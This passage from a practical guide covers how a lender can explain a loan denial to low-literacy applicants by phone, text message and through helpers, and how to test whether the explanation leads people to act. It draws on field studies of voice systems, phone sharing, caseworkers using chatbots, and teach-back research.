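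*Evaluation of IVR Data Collection UIs for Untrained Rural Users* (Lerer, Ward and Amarasinghe, 2010) describes an automated phone survey of more than 150 schoolteachers in Uganda who had attended a training course. The researchers revised the survey as they listened to the results. An early version asked people to press 1 to begin, but 55% failed to do so and only 8% completed the survey. Volunteers said that using the keypad during a call was the hardest part.

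The researchers then stopped asking people to press keys and recorded their spoken answers instead, without automatic speech recognition. They shortened the instructions, cutting one 26-word prompt to "What is your name?", and had a Ugandan re-record everything. The final version went to 49 teachers, of whom 63% answered every question and 18% answered some. Excluding calls that failed for other reasons, such as a bad line, 78% answered every question.

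These teachers could read, so people with low literacy might do worse. Each version also went to different people and changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each change helped. But some of the lessons are basic enough to follow anyway. Almost nobody succeeded until the researchers added a text message the day before the call and a chime at the start. People also kept saying "Hello? Hello?" over the instructions, so the researchers had the recording begin by telling them that they were not talking to a real person. A lender should do the same, and tell people in advance when it will call.

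The recording also needs to explain the beep. In Gujarat, a beep signalled people's turn to answer, but the recording never mentioned it, and many people answered too early or not at all. Over 80% of the farmers in both groups still said it was easy to get information from the system, so a lender can't rely on customers' ratings to find such faults.

### When the system mishears

Voice assistants built on language models can take whole sentences, so callers no longer have to guess which single word will work. The system still has to recognise what they said. Researchers usually measure how well it does this with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

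In *Rapid Collection of Spontaneous Speech Corpora using Telephonic Community Forums*, a 2018 paper on phone recordings from Pakistan, a recogniser trained on 9.5 hours of speech had a word error rate of 24%. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but the figure shows how high error rates can be in a language with few recordings to learn from. If errors were spread evenly, a recogniser with that error rate would get every word of a ten-word sentence right only about 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰). With an error rate of 5%, it would still do so only about 60% of the time.

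Most speech recognition errors are harmless, but some reverse the meaning. Suppose a voice assistant asks Amina about the late repayment and she answers, "I didn't pay late." If the system transcribes this as "I did pay late", it may tell her to wait until April, when correcting the record would have got her the loan straight away. A language model could then explain the wrong advice fluently, and Amina would have no transcript to check. The lender should therefore measure how often calls end with the wrong advice, as well as how many words the system gets wrong. It should use recordings of its own customers speaking their own languages over ordinary phone lines.

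A long series of spoken choices makes errors more likely even when each choice is simple. In Gujarat, the hardest part of the farmers' tasks was a sequence of four choices. If the system recognizes each choice with 94% accuracy, the chance that it recognizes all four correctly is 0.94⁴, or 78%.

After any answer that affects what Amina should do, the assistant should repeat what it heard and ask whether that is right: "You paid the sixty dollars on time. Yes or no?" If she says no, or the system can't understand her, it should pass the call to a person. The lender should also use fixed recordings for dates and amounts, so that a language model never generates them.

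People also make fewer errors when they give details to a live operator than when they use an electronic form or text message. Medhi and colleagues asked 13 health workers and hospital staff, all of whom could read, to report patient data by phone. They made errors in 4.2% of entries on electronic forms, 4.5% by text message and 0.45% when they spoke to a live operator. As a result, a health programme switched from its planned electronic forms to an operator. An operator who takes a disputed repayment date from Amina should be similarly reliable, and the lender would need one only for the customers who ask.

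The language of the call needs the same care. *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2015), a review of research, describes phone services that used a region's official language, or one recommended by a local charity, but whose callers turned out to speak a different language. Sometimes a foreign word is clearer than a translation, as for some people in India who recognised "jaundice" more easily in English than in Hindi. The lender can settle this by asking Amina, when she applies, which language she wants, and by recording the message with a local speaker.

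### Who else is listening

A lender that calls Amina's number may reach someone else. Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2022), in *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, measured how common sharing is by analysing records from both of Togo's mobile networks. They looked at whether each SIM card, which carries a person's phone number, made calls or sent texts from more than one phone in a month, and whether each phone worked with more than one SIM card. (Strictly, they counted SIM slots, since some phones have two.)

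In October 2020, 22% of SIM cards and 7% of phones were shared in this sense. Among people who later registered for a cash aid programme, the figures were 33% and 12%. Rural SIM cards were about one and a half times as likely to be shared as urban ones, and phones linked to women were 17% more likely to be shared than those linked to men.

The true figures for phone sharing must be higher, because the records cannot show when a family shares one phone with one SIM card. A 2009 survey in Kenya, cited by Aiken and colleagues, found that 85% of people used a phone but only 44% owned one. The person named on an account may also not be the phone's owner. In Togolese households with one phone, the husband often owned it but registered his wife for the aid, because women received more.

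Togo's aid programme also chose at random who would get money first, and those people's SIM cards were then 8% more likely to be shared than the SIM cards of people still waiting. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that someone who had a phone to herself when she applied still does.

Amina mostly needs privacy from her family and neighbours. GiveDirectly's recipients worried that both would learn how poor they were. Speaking aloud adds to the risk. Medhi Thies describes women who were too shy to speak up while testing a voice system, one of them because her in-laws were listening outside the room. If Amina says "I paid that loan back on time", everyone nearby learns that she borrowed money, which they wouldn't learn if she pressed a key.

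Keys are therefore better for privacy, but the Ugandan calls suggest that they are hard to use on a mobile phone. Practice could make them easier. When Amina applies, the lender can ask her to choose a short secret number and enter it once during a call, with someone guiding her. In the Bangalore trial, all 20 people who used the drawings managed to enter a code, though with help.

The number must differ from her mobile money PIN, and the lender should tell her that it will never ask for that PIN. Otherwise it would teach customers to give their codes to any caller who asks, making them easier to defraud.

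The lender should also ask the applicant when she usually has the phone to herself, and whether she wants calls or texts at all. If she wants a relative or an agent to take the call with her, she can arrange for them to join her then.

### A call for Amina

The recording below follows these rules. The lender first plays a chime at the time Amina chose. In the United States, the lender would still have to send her a written notice.

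| Part | Recorded words |
|---|---|
| Opening | Hello. This is a recorded message for Amina. You are not talking to a real person. If you are Amina, look at your phone and press your secret number. |
| Decision | We cannot lend you two hundred dollars today. |
| What to do | Ask again on the tenth of April or later. Until then, pay every loan on time. |
| Reason | Our record shows that you paid back sixty dollars late in October. That is why we said no. |
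| What to do, again | Remember, ask again on the tenth of April or later. We will text you the date. |
| A person | If you paid on time, or want help, press one to talk to a person. |
| Replay | To hear this again, just wait. |

The script has 108 words and takes 54 seconds at a slow 120 words a minute, plus the time Amina needs to enter her number. The call does not mention a loan until she has entered it. If the number is wrong, or nobody enters one, the lender ends the call and tries again at the next time she suggested.

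The recording gives Amina one exact date to remember, and it is the last date she hears. The written notice gives the day of the late repayment, 9 October, but the recording says only "in October", which should be enough for her to recognise the loan. The recording also leaves out the $800 limit on her other debts and the offer's end date, 9 June. The lender can tell her both in a reminder call in late March, but someone already close to the limit would need to hear about it in the first call.

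The message replays if the applicant stays on the line, which suits someone who is nervous about pressing keys. If she is still there after the second playing, the lender should connect her to a person automatically. If nobody is free, the lender should call her again. Asking her to return the call is less reliable, because many people in the four-country interviews couldn't find a missed call in their phone's menus and dialled every number from scratch.

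The follow-up text has to help Amina without giving her away. Of 27 phone users in those interviews who used their phones only for voice calls, 24 could not type a single word, so the lender should not expect a reply. Most people couldn't read the words in their mobile-money receipts either, but almost all could pick out the numbers and knew what they meant. They had more trouble with receipts that listed several transactions. The text should therefore contain very little:

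> Amina: 10 April. Free call:

The lender's number would follow. Amina would then have the two things she is most likely to forget, and anyone else who picked up the phone would see only a name, a date and a number. She could also dial the number from the screen or show it to someone she trusts.

Texting habits differ, so the lender should check those of its own customers. Some of the young Filipinos in the interviews had left school by the eighth grade and still sent up to 100 texts a day, partly because a one-minute call cost about seven times as much as a text. They might well prefer a fuller message.

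Entering the secret number is the step most likely to fail, since more than half of the Ugandan teachers couldn't press a single key when a recording asked them to. If many customers get stuck there despite the practice, the lender should have a person call instead. That person could ask for Amina and check that she is free to talk before playing the recording or reading it to her.

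## Explaining through a helper

Amina's sister may be the one who hears the recording or reads the text message, and she then decides how much Amina learns about the refusal. People with low literacy often use technology through someone else, so a lender has to write its explanation for both the helper and the applicant.

### Three patterns of help

In *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (2010), Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues studied people in two slums of Bangalore, India, who could not use devices such as phones or video players on their own. The table shows how the three patterns they found apply to a denial.

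| Pattern | Example from Bangalore | What it could mean after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| The helper operates the system (surrogate usage) | A call-centre worker looked up film news at work for her sister | An agent applies for Amina and brings back the answer |
| The helper enables the person (proximate enabling) | An employer found a number and dialled it, and a domestic worker then talked to her daughter | Her sister dials the lender and hands Amina the phone |
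| The helper interprets (proximate translation) | A 12-year-old read her mother a text message about phone credit | Her sister reads her the notice |

Amina learns most reliably when the helper only enables her to use the system, because she then hears the lender's own words. When an agent operates it for her, she hears only what the agent remembers and thinks worth repeating. One young man in Bangalore who fixed his neighbours' televisions never explained what he had done, because he thought it might confuse them. Leaving out the explanation does no harm with a television, but Amina needs the details of a denial to act on it.

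People chose their helpers carefully. A 65-year-old woman let her grandson or daughter dial her calls, but not her neighbour, who might overhear and spread rumours. Another woman waited to play a film until the neighbours she trusted came home. Someone who waits for a trusted helper to explain a denial notice could miss a deadline.

### What helpers did near Chennai and Boston

Helpers often do much more than pass on a message. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed people in southern India and the United States in 2023 about what happens after an application stalls or fails. In villages near Chennai, families from the Irula, a marginalised tribal community, were applying for free land deeds, which they need before they can build a house. In two cities near Boston, people on low incomes were applying for public housing or rent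 vouchers, or trying to keep them.

| People interviewed | Near Chennai | Near Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 6 |
| Helpers | 2 coordinators and a lawyer from a non-governmental organisation (NGO) | 2 case managers and 3 lawyers |
| Officials | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 15 |

Officials at both sites made the decisions without algorithms. Karusala and colleagues chose housing because governments are developing automated tools for it, and they acknowledge that an algorithm could change how people respond to a refusal.

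Near Chennai, families who followed up on an application lost a day's pay, travelled to a government office and paid for photocopies. Officials asked for bribes, forgot applications or claimed they had never received them. Many women hesitated to meet officials alone, and some feared retaliation. Residents of one village believed that their local leader had moved them down the housing queue because they had not supported him in an election.

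The NGO's coordinators, who were Irula themselves, prepared the applications and went to many of the meetings. They told families to keep a copy, and at each follow-up they asked the official to sign and date it so that nobody could later deny having seen it. They could also hand an application directly to the head of the district on Mondays, when junior officials had to be in the room. If an official still did not respond, they could file a request under India's right-to-information law to trace the application. The lawyer could threaten to go to court. In one village, the leader connected the water supply as soon as the lawyer intervened.

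Some families succeeded only as a group. The district repeatedly refused widow's cards to women whose husbands had disappeared, because they had no death certificates. When the women went together to demand the cards and the press took notice, the district issued them at once.

Near Boston, the housing authority sent its letters by certified mail and generally gave people ten days to reply. One woman checked on her application regularly for about a decade, then found that her name was no longer on the list. Staff only told her to reapply. Case managers there explained options to clients in the clients' own language and sometimes asked a friend the client trusted to help explain. One case manager noticed that staff were demanding information that the state's rules did not require.

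Lawyers helped people present their case in a way the authority would accept. A tenant facing the loss of her home might only apologise and promise that it won't happen again. Her lawyer would show that she is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication, which gives the authority a reason to believe the promise. The lawyer would also know about legal protections that the tenant may not think to mention, such as the right to have rules adjusted for a disability.

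One applicant near Boston won an appeal after the authority refused her priority status. Her case manager had explained the refusal and guided her through the appeal, but she told the interviewers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." The case manager's explanation failed by the usual measures of understanding, although the applicant got what she needed. She also said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody.

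Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information about what to do is necessary but not enough for people to challenge a decision. Their interviews support this for disputes with officials who can ignore or punish an applicant, but are weaker evidence for cases like Amina's, where the lender has promised to approve the loan if she waits until April. The interviews also cannot show how much more often people succeed with a helper. An NGO worker translated from Tamil, and helpers introduced the researchers to many of the applicants, so people who gave up alone are probably missing.

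### Asking before refusing

Karusala and colleagues recommend asking applicants for missing information or context before denying them. The Boston-area housing authority already does this for people with criminal records by sending a letter that lets them respond to a possible denial. The researchers suggest that an algorithm could ask for more information when a case is close to the cut-off. In a news article from Harvard's engineering school, Karusala argued that designers should work on preventing denials, not only on explaining them.

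Asking the helper a simple question can prevent a wrongful denial. Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) describes Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker who cannot read, so her daughter had to file her claims through the app. The system instantly refused her retirement claim because it listed her as a man. The claim was approved a month later, but only because she knew someone at a farmworkers' confederation who got the case to the social security institute's directors. Asking her daughter to confirm de Brito's sex before refusing the claim would have spared them the wrongful denial and the month's wait.

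Amina's lender should ask about a doubtful record before refusing an applicant whenever correcting that record would add more points than the applicant is short. Amina is 17 points short and lost 20 for the late repayment, so the lender should first ask her whether she paid on time. If she were 25 points short, her answer would not change the decision, and the lender could ask in the notice instead.

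Asking first works only if the question reaches the applicant. The housing authority's deputy director said few people answered the letters and wondered whether the letters had arrived. Karusala and colleagues suggest letting applicants name a helper whom the institution will also contact. An automated system could also ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them.

### Explanations that need no helper

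There is a good case for explanations that people can use alone, because helpers are not always available and people can come to depend on them. The woman near Boston who won her appeal was no better prepared to make another. But a woman in Bangalore who watched a 10-year-old start a video disc memorised the buttons and did it herself from then on. People can learn from help, but mainly when they see what the helper does and can soon repeat it, and denials seldom give them that chance.

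Finding enough helpers is a further problem. According to CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2024), an audit by Brazil's federal comptroller's office, the country's social security institute (INSS) denied about 1.7 million people at least one pension or benefit in 2022, of the kinds that its system can decide automatically. If each person needed one hour of help and a full-time helper could give 1,500 hours of help a year, Brazil would need about 1,140 helpers. At 20 hours each, it would need nearly 23,000. The coordinators near Chennai might attend several follow-up meetings in a week or two, and the whole process took years, so 20 hours may be too few for a difficult case. Near Boston, most legal organisations concentrated on keeping people in their homes, which left few to help people who had been refused a home.

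An explanation that Amina can use alone also lets her keep her refusal private. But research on people who manage without a helper often leaves out people like her. For example, *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports interviews with ten people about using a language model to deal with US food assistance. All had been refused at least once, but the researchers recruited them on Reddit, and nine had a degree.

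The explanation should be enough by itself if the applicant only has to wait, pay or make a phone call. If she has to gather evidence, argue with an official or meet a legal standard, the lender should put her in touch with a helper from the start. Amina should need only the explanation if she did repay late, but she should get a helper if she repaid on time and the lender disputes that.

### Helpers who depend on a system themselves

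Few studies follow an automated decision through a helper to the person it concerns. The closest large-scale study is the Brazilian audit, which compares how often the INSS refused applications that arrived by different routes. The partner organisations in the table have agreed to help people apply.

| Route | Applications decided in 2022 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Branch office | 78,775 | 50.7% |
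| App | 1,921,428 | 55.9% |
| Phone line | 606,864 | 59.9% |
| Partner organisation | 775,096 | 61.4% |

The auditors suggest that branch staff may give better advice about who qualifies and which documents to bring. They attribute the partners' high refusal rate to the many rural claims that partners handle, which often need extra paperwork. Either could be right, but the CGU had no data on the applicants' backgrounds, so the table does not show whether a helper improves an applicant's chances.

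Getting people to ask again seems worthwhile. About a quarter of the people the INSS refused applied again, and 27% of those got a benefit. Another 39,406 people succeeded after a review. In a separate check, the institute's own supervisors did not uphold 51.8% of 15,537 refusals. That sample may not represent all refusals, but it suggests that many people gave up on claims they could have won.

Helpers also need access to the facts of the case. The phone line's staff could not open a caller's account in the app, so they answered from general scripts. The institute's chatbot gave standard replies and offered no way to reach a person. Only 4% of the app's users used the chatbot for support, while 44% called the phone line.

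Some helpers now use chatbots. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without help. The other 94 saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, and the researchers varied the share that were right from 53% to 100%.

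The control group got 49% of the answers right. Caseworkers who saw the most accurate suggestions (96% to 100% right) scored 27 percentage points higher, but they would have done much better by following every suggestion. The next table covers the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Suggestion | Easy questions | Medium | Hard | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 54% | 22% | 38% |
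| Correct | 85% | 79% | 68% | 73% |
| Wrong | 30% | 22% | 13% | 19% |

By these figures, a chatbot helps caseworkers on the easy questions only if it is right more than about four-fifths of the time. If it is right with probability p, caseworkers should get 85p + 30(1 − p) per cent of those questions right, compared with 75% alone. The four-fifths figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy. On the hard questions, being right one-sixth of the time is enough. The calculation assumes that caseworkers follow a poor chatbot as readily as a good one. The experiment suggests that they do, since their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

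The questions tested knowledge of the rules, and nobody had to explain a denial. Still, the result suggests that a lender should give a helper the reason, date and debt limit in writing. Any caseworker who had these could easily explain them to Amina, and a chatbot's guess could only make matters worse. A chatbot is more useful for unusual questions, such as whether a benefit she receives counts as income.

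Caseworkers may not use a chatbot much. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a 14-week trial of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it. They asked an average of 14 questions each, about one a week, and use fell over time. The chatbot's answers were at a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, so a caseworker would have to reword them for a client like Amina.

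A language model could also replace the human helper. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on 240 simulated requests for social services, and the best one chose exactly the right services 67.5% of the time. The strongest current models were not tested and would probably do better. But another language model played the client, so the test does not show how well a model would help someone who is frightened, speaks a local language or leaves out important information.

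### How help goes wrong

An agent who charges for each application earns more if Amina keeps applying. If the fee is $2 and she applies in January, February and March, she pays $6 for three certain refusals. The date in her own message, 10 April, should protect her from this. Unpaid help can create obligations too. Women in Bangalore returned favours by looking after children or sharing food.

Messages also change as people pass them on. A sister who reads "late repayment", "deposits" and "debts" might tell Amina to pay off her debts, because that is the advice people usually give. Professionals are also selective in what they use. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of US caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle.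 Those caseworkers were making decisions rather than relaying them, but a helper who sees only "43 points" may likewise not know what to do with it.

Helpers can learn or do more than the applicant intended. In Brazil people give helpers the password to their government account, which also gives access to many other services. Applicants can authorise a helper officially, but the auditors found that this requires a driving licence, a federal job or online banking with an approved bank. Many of the people who most need help have none of these.

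An agent who earns commission from the lender has little reason to report that the lender's records are wrong. Even an independent helper may hesitate to challenge an institution. The coordinators near Chennai got results partly because they were on good terms with officials, whom they would need again for the next family. Nobody there reported that this held them back, but it is a reason to give Amina the number of an advice service that the lender does not pay.

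### A message for Amina and a sheet for her helper

The lender can reduce these problems by writing two versions of the explanation from the same file. Amina gets the short message, on paper or as a recording. Her helper gets a sheet with the exact reasons, the evidence that would matter and the deadlines. This sheet replaces the page headed "All the reasons". In this example, the lender refused her on 9 December and accepts review requests for 60 days.

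| Part | Helper's sheet |
|---|---|
| Read this to Amina first | We cannot lend you $200 today. Ask again on 10 April or later. Until then, pay every loan on time. Do not owe other lenders more than $800. |
| Decision | A computer scored Amina's request on 9 December. She had 43 points and needed 60. |
| Why she lost points | 20 points: she paid back $60 on 9 October, and it was due on 4 October. 18 points: she had regular deposits in only 6 of the last 12 months. 5 points: she owes other lenders $500. |
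| If she paid on time | She would have 63 points and could have the loan now. Send us a receipt or payment message dated 4 October or earlier. Ask for a review by 7 February. |
| If she paid late | The late payment stops counting after 9 April. She will get the loan if she follows the steps above and asks by 9 June. |
| What will not work | Paying off the $500 now would give her only 48 points. Asking again before 10 April will fail. |
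| Help | The lender's free number, and the number of an independent advice service. |

The sheet opens with the words of Amina's message, so the helper doesn't have to summarise it. Amina can replay the recording if what the helper reads sounds different. The helper may be a child, like the 12-year-old in Bangalore, and a child could manage the top row. The other rows are for a caseworker or an adult who is used to forms. They list each fact's points and consequence side by side, so the reader doesn't need to know how the scoring works.

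The sheet also reveals Amina's debts, so the lender needs her consent before it shows the sheet to anyone. It should ask her when she applies, at a time when she has the phone to herself, because she can hardly refuse her sister while her sister is listening. Three questions would do:

- May your sister know when you can ask again?
- May she know why we said no?
- May she ask us to check our record for you?

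Each "yes" from Amina would let the lender send her sister only the matching part of the sheet. Someone who agreed while expecting a loan may feel differently after a refusal, so the lender should speak to Amina first and ask again before it sends the sheet. If it cannot reach her, it should not send her sister anything.

Her sister would then get her own code, so Amina never has to share her secret number or her mobile-money PIN. The code should open only this denial and expire on 9 June. It should not let her sister borrow money or change the phone number on the account. Amina should be able to cancel it with one call.

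Nobody has tested this pair of documents, and the consent questions add three more things for Amina to understand. If she finds them confusing, the lender can leave out the sheet and offer a joint call instead, in which staff explain the refusal while her sister listens. Amina then hears everything her sister hears and can end the call if she changes her mind.

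## Testing whether people act and succeed

Nobody has tried out the call, the folded notice or the helper's sheet, but Amina's lender can find most of their faults before it relies on them. It makes sense to start with the cheapest test:

1. Rerun the lender's own rules to check that the advice would reverse each denial.
2. Explain the advice to a small group that includes people who can't read, and ask them to say it back.
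3. Send it to a few hundred denied applicants by the route the lender will really use.
4. Give it to a randomly chosen half of denied applicants and compare the two halves' next decisions.

US makers of non-prescription medicines work in a similar order. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), guidance from the US medicines regulator, recommends comparing drafts of a label in small studies before testing one on a larger group. The FDA warns that understanding a label does not predict what people will do with the drug, so companies need a separate study of actual use. It lets companies leave out people who can't read English, but a lender would have to include them.

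### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading score | School grade from a readability formula | It stays the same if the date is wrong |
| Stated satisfaction | People who say they like the explanation or find it clear | People want to please the interviewer |
| Teach-back accuracy | People who can say in their own words what to do and when | They may forget before they can act |
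| Step taken | People who did what the explanation advised, out of everyone denied | Some would have done it anyway |
| Approval on reapplying or appeal | People who then got a yes, out of everyone denied | It looks better if the lender leaves out people who gave up |
| Wasted effort | People who acted and got another denial, out of everyone who acted | It falls to zero if the explanation puts everyone off |

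Satisfaction is easy to measure but probably the least reliable of these measures. In the internship experiments, volunteers preferred the forms that slowed them down. *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) shows that differences in status add to the problem. An interviewer showed men in Bangalore the same video clip on two identical phones and mentioned that she was working on the video player in one of them. The men were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer her phone as the other. With a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, they were five times as likely, and rickshaw drivers chose her phone even when its picture was obviously worse.

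A borrower has even more reason to flatter a lender. Dell and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests asking about events and behaviour instead of opinions, so "What will you do in April?" is a better question than "Was this clear?"

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, offer a more careful questionnaire. They call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. People rate seven statements about the information:

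- it is clear and easy to understand;
- it helps them understand the reasons;
- it is relevant to their circumstances;
- it is socially appropriate;
- it lets them correct misunderstandings about their situation;
- it lets them identify at least one feasible action;
- it lets them break an action into steps.

The researchers tried it on 165 online workers, using invented cases about loans and about employees who might resign. Some workers chose the more actionable of two explanations. They favoured explanations that named steps over counterfactual ones, and liked descriptions of a typical case least. The others rated explanations on the seven statements, and their ratings broadly agreed. But for loans, explanations that named steps scored reliably higher than counterfactual ones on only two statements, those about reasons and steps. Singh and colleagues analyse each statement separately,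 because a high score for clarity could otherwise hide a low score for steps.

The questionnaire measures whether people think they could act. None of its statements is about whether the action would work, so a false explanation could score well if it was polite and clear. The workers also read the statements on a screen and rated them on a scale. Amina would probably find it easier if someone asked her aloud what she could do now and wrote down her answer.

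### Checking the advice on real files

The lender can run the first test without volunteers. For each denied file, a program makes the changes the message asks for and sets every other fact to the worst value the message allows. For Amina, that means no more deposits and $800 of debts. If she applies on 9 April, the late repayment still counts and she gets 40 points. On 10 April she gets exactly 60 and passes.

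The program should also test the last day of the offer. On 9 June, Amina still has 60 points. By 9 July, she would have 57 because one of her six months of deposits would be more than a year old. The lender therefore can't extend the offer by a month unless it also lowers her debt limit to $500.

Testing whether people act and succeed is still necessary after checking that the reasons are true. Arunkumar examined 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full. In 37% of them, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the denial.

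### Teach-back with a small group

Next, a researcher plays the recording to about 20 people, perhaps ten of whom can't read. The researcher might then say, "I want to check that I explained this well. What would you tell your sister to do?" A correct answer includes the step and the date. If the answer is wrong, the researcher explains in other words and asks again.

The lender should score people's first answers, because most customers will hear only the recording. It should also keep the exact words of wrong answers, because mistakes such as "pay off my debts" and "ask again in March" need different corrections. The FDA advises against multiple-choice answers such as "talk to a doctor", because people pick them when they don't know the answer. People would pick "call the lender" for the same reason. The FDA also points out that using a trained interviewer can prevent people from failing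 just because they couldn't read the question.

A group this small can find faults but can't show how common they are. If a phrase confuses one non-reader in five, the chance that it will confuse at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With five non-readers, the chance is 67%. After each revision, the lender needs to test with people who haven't heard the earlier version.

Teach-back comes from health care, where staff use it to help patients as well as to test explanations. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies and judged the method effective in 19. The study closest to Amina's case was a randomised trial with 408 emergency patients with low health literacy. Those who did teach-back understood their medicines and follow-up instructions better, but were no more satisfied. In another study, 86% of 42 patients with lung disease used an inhaler correctly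 after one round of teach-back, and all did after two.

The count of 19 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Talevski and colleagues rated only four of the studies as strong and seven as weak. They also count *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018) as a success. This trial is especially relevant because it took place on a telephone helpline. Nurses had two hours of training, and the researchers surveyed 637 callers. By Talevski and colleagues' own figures, the callers' gains in confidence and knowledge fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 for both).

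Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 parents and carers. The strongest evidence was that parents and carers gave children more accurate doses of medicine. Many programmes also used aids such as pictures or a dosing syringe, so teach-back may not explain all of the improvement. Şenol and colleagues stress that the method tests how clearly the professional explained something, not the listener's memory. Staff who treat it as a memory test can cause offence. The *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies in which teach-back improved understanding and recall but lowered satisfaction, and patients in one study found it "condescending".

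People may later forget an explanation they could repeat right after hearing it. In a study of 171 people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall, but the gain was gone after two weeks. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) followed 311 adults for longer. More than three-quarters of them had no formal schooling. Before joining a malaria trial, half watched a video of acted scenes in their own language and half heard the usual spoken explanation. The researchers then tested everyone with recorded questions, so nobody had to read. The median score was 64% after the video and 40% after the usual explanation.

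Afolabi and colleagues estimated that a typical person's score would halve after 67 days with the video and after 41 days without it. Amina has to wait 122 days, though she has much less to remember than the Gambians did. The lender should still test people's recall again in March, and its reminder call is probably essential.

### Measuring literacy without shaming people

The lender also needs to know whether the explanation works for people who read little. Asking about schooling is an unreliable way to identify them. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2020) report that among women who had completed six years of school, only 10% in Nigeria could read a simple sentence, compared with more than 90% in Rwanda. Pritchett and Sandefur (2017) calculate that even if every Nigerian woman had completed grade six, the share who could not read would have fallen only from 58% to 53%. People with the same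 schooling may also differ in literacy depending on their age. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (2022) compares people born between 1950 and 2000 in 87 countries and finds that literacy after five years of school stagnated or declined.

A reading test is more accurate, but it can humiliate people. *A radiation therapist's guide to health literacy* cites a US study in which about 40% of 202 patients with low health literacy admitted feeling ashamed. According to *Shame, health literacy and consent*, some people may avoid a service altogether to keep the problem hidden. However, *Health Literacy 2.0* describes two US health systems that have recorded answers to brief screening questions from more than 615,000 patients, usually in under a minute each. It also cites research in which 90% of patients thought it useful for doctors and nurses to know about such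 difficulties. An applicant might still fear that a lender would hold these difficulties against her, whereas patients have good reason to tell a nurse.

A single question may not be enough to identify people with limited reading ability. In *The Single Item Literacy Screener*, Morris, MacLean and colleagues (2006) asked 999 adults with diabetes how often they needed help to read material from a doctor or pharmacy, then gave them a reading test. The question identified only 54% of those with limited reading ability. Most people answered it on paper. In a small set of interviews described in the radiation therapists' guide, patients found the words "how often" and "help" potentially embarrassing.

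These errors can hide a real difference between good and weak readers. In Morris and colleagues' sample, 40% of the people who reported difficulty had limited reading ability, compared with 10% of those who reported none. If an explanation helped good readers 10 percentage points more than it helped weak readers, a lender that sorted people by their answers to this question would see a gap of only about 3 points.

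As a simple alternative, interviewers in household surveys ask people to read one sentence and note whether they manage it alone, with help or not at all. An independent researcher could do this in private, in the person's own language, and let them decline. The lender should never see anyone's individual result.

### An invented pilot

Suppose the lender sends the new explanation to 300 denied people by phone, at the times they chose.

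| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 300 | – | – |
| Received the message | 240 | 80% | 60 |
| Could repeat the step | 150 | 62.5% | 90 |
| Took the step | 75 | 50% | 75 |
| Got approved | 30 | 40% | 45 |

The largest number of people drop out at the second link, where 90 heard the message but could not repeat the step. The largest share drops out at the last link, where 60% of those who acted were denied again. The lender should deal with the last link first, because these people made the effort and still got no loan. If it raised understanding to 80% and left the advice alone, about 38 people would get loans, but the number denied again would rise from 45 to about 58. If it instead corrected the advice so that 80% of those who acted succeeded, 60 people would get loans and 15 would be denied again.

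The lender can look at the 45 files to see what went wrong. Suppose 25 people owed too much, 12 applied before their date and 8 repaid late again. The lender should have told those 25 people the debt limit in the first call. If all of them had kept within it, approvals would have risen to 55. If none had kept within it and none had applied, approvals would have stayed at 30, but wasted effort would have fallen from 60% to 40%.

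The lender should next look at the 90 people who could not repeat the step, because their wrong answers should show which sentence to change. It should then ask the 75 who understood but did nothing why they did not act. If someone did not act because they no longer needed the money, the explanation has not failed.

Setting the pass mark in advance stops the lender from interpreting a weak result as a good one. Under the FDA's approach, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above the target. In the pilot, 62.5% of those who received the message could repeat the step, with an interval from about 56% to 69%. If the target was 60%, the explanation did not pass.

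Asking the 240 people in the pilot to repeat the step also teaches and reminds them, so the pilot may overstate how often customers who get only the recording will act. Some people who can't repeat the step will still take it, for example because a sister remembers the date, so the lender should check every file, including those of people who failed teach-back.

### Following people to their next decision

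The pilot can't show how many of the 75 would have reapplied without the new explanation. To find out, the lender has to randomly assign people to get the new or old version, then count results for everyone in each group, including people the message never reached.

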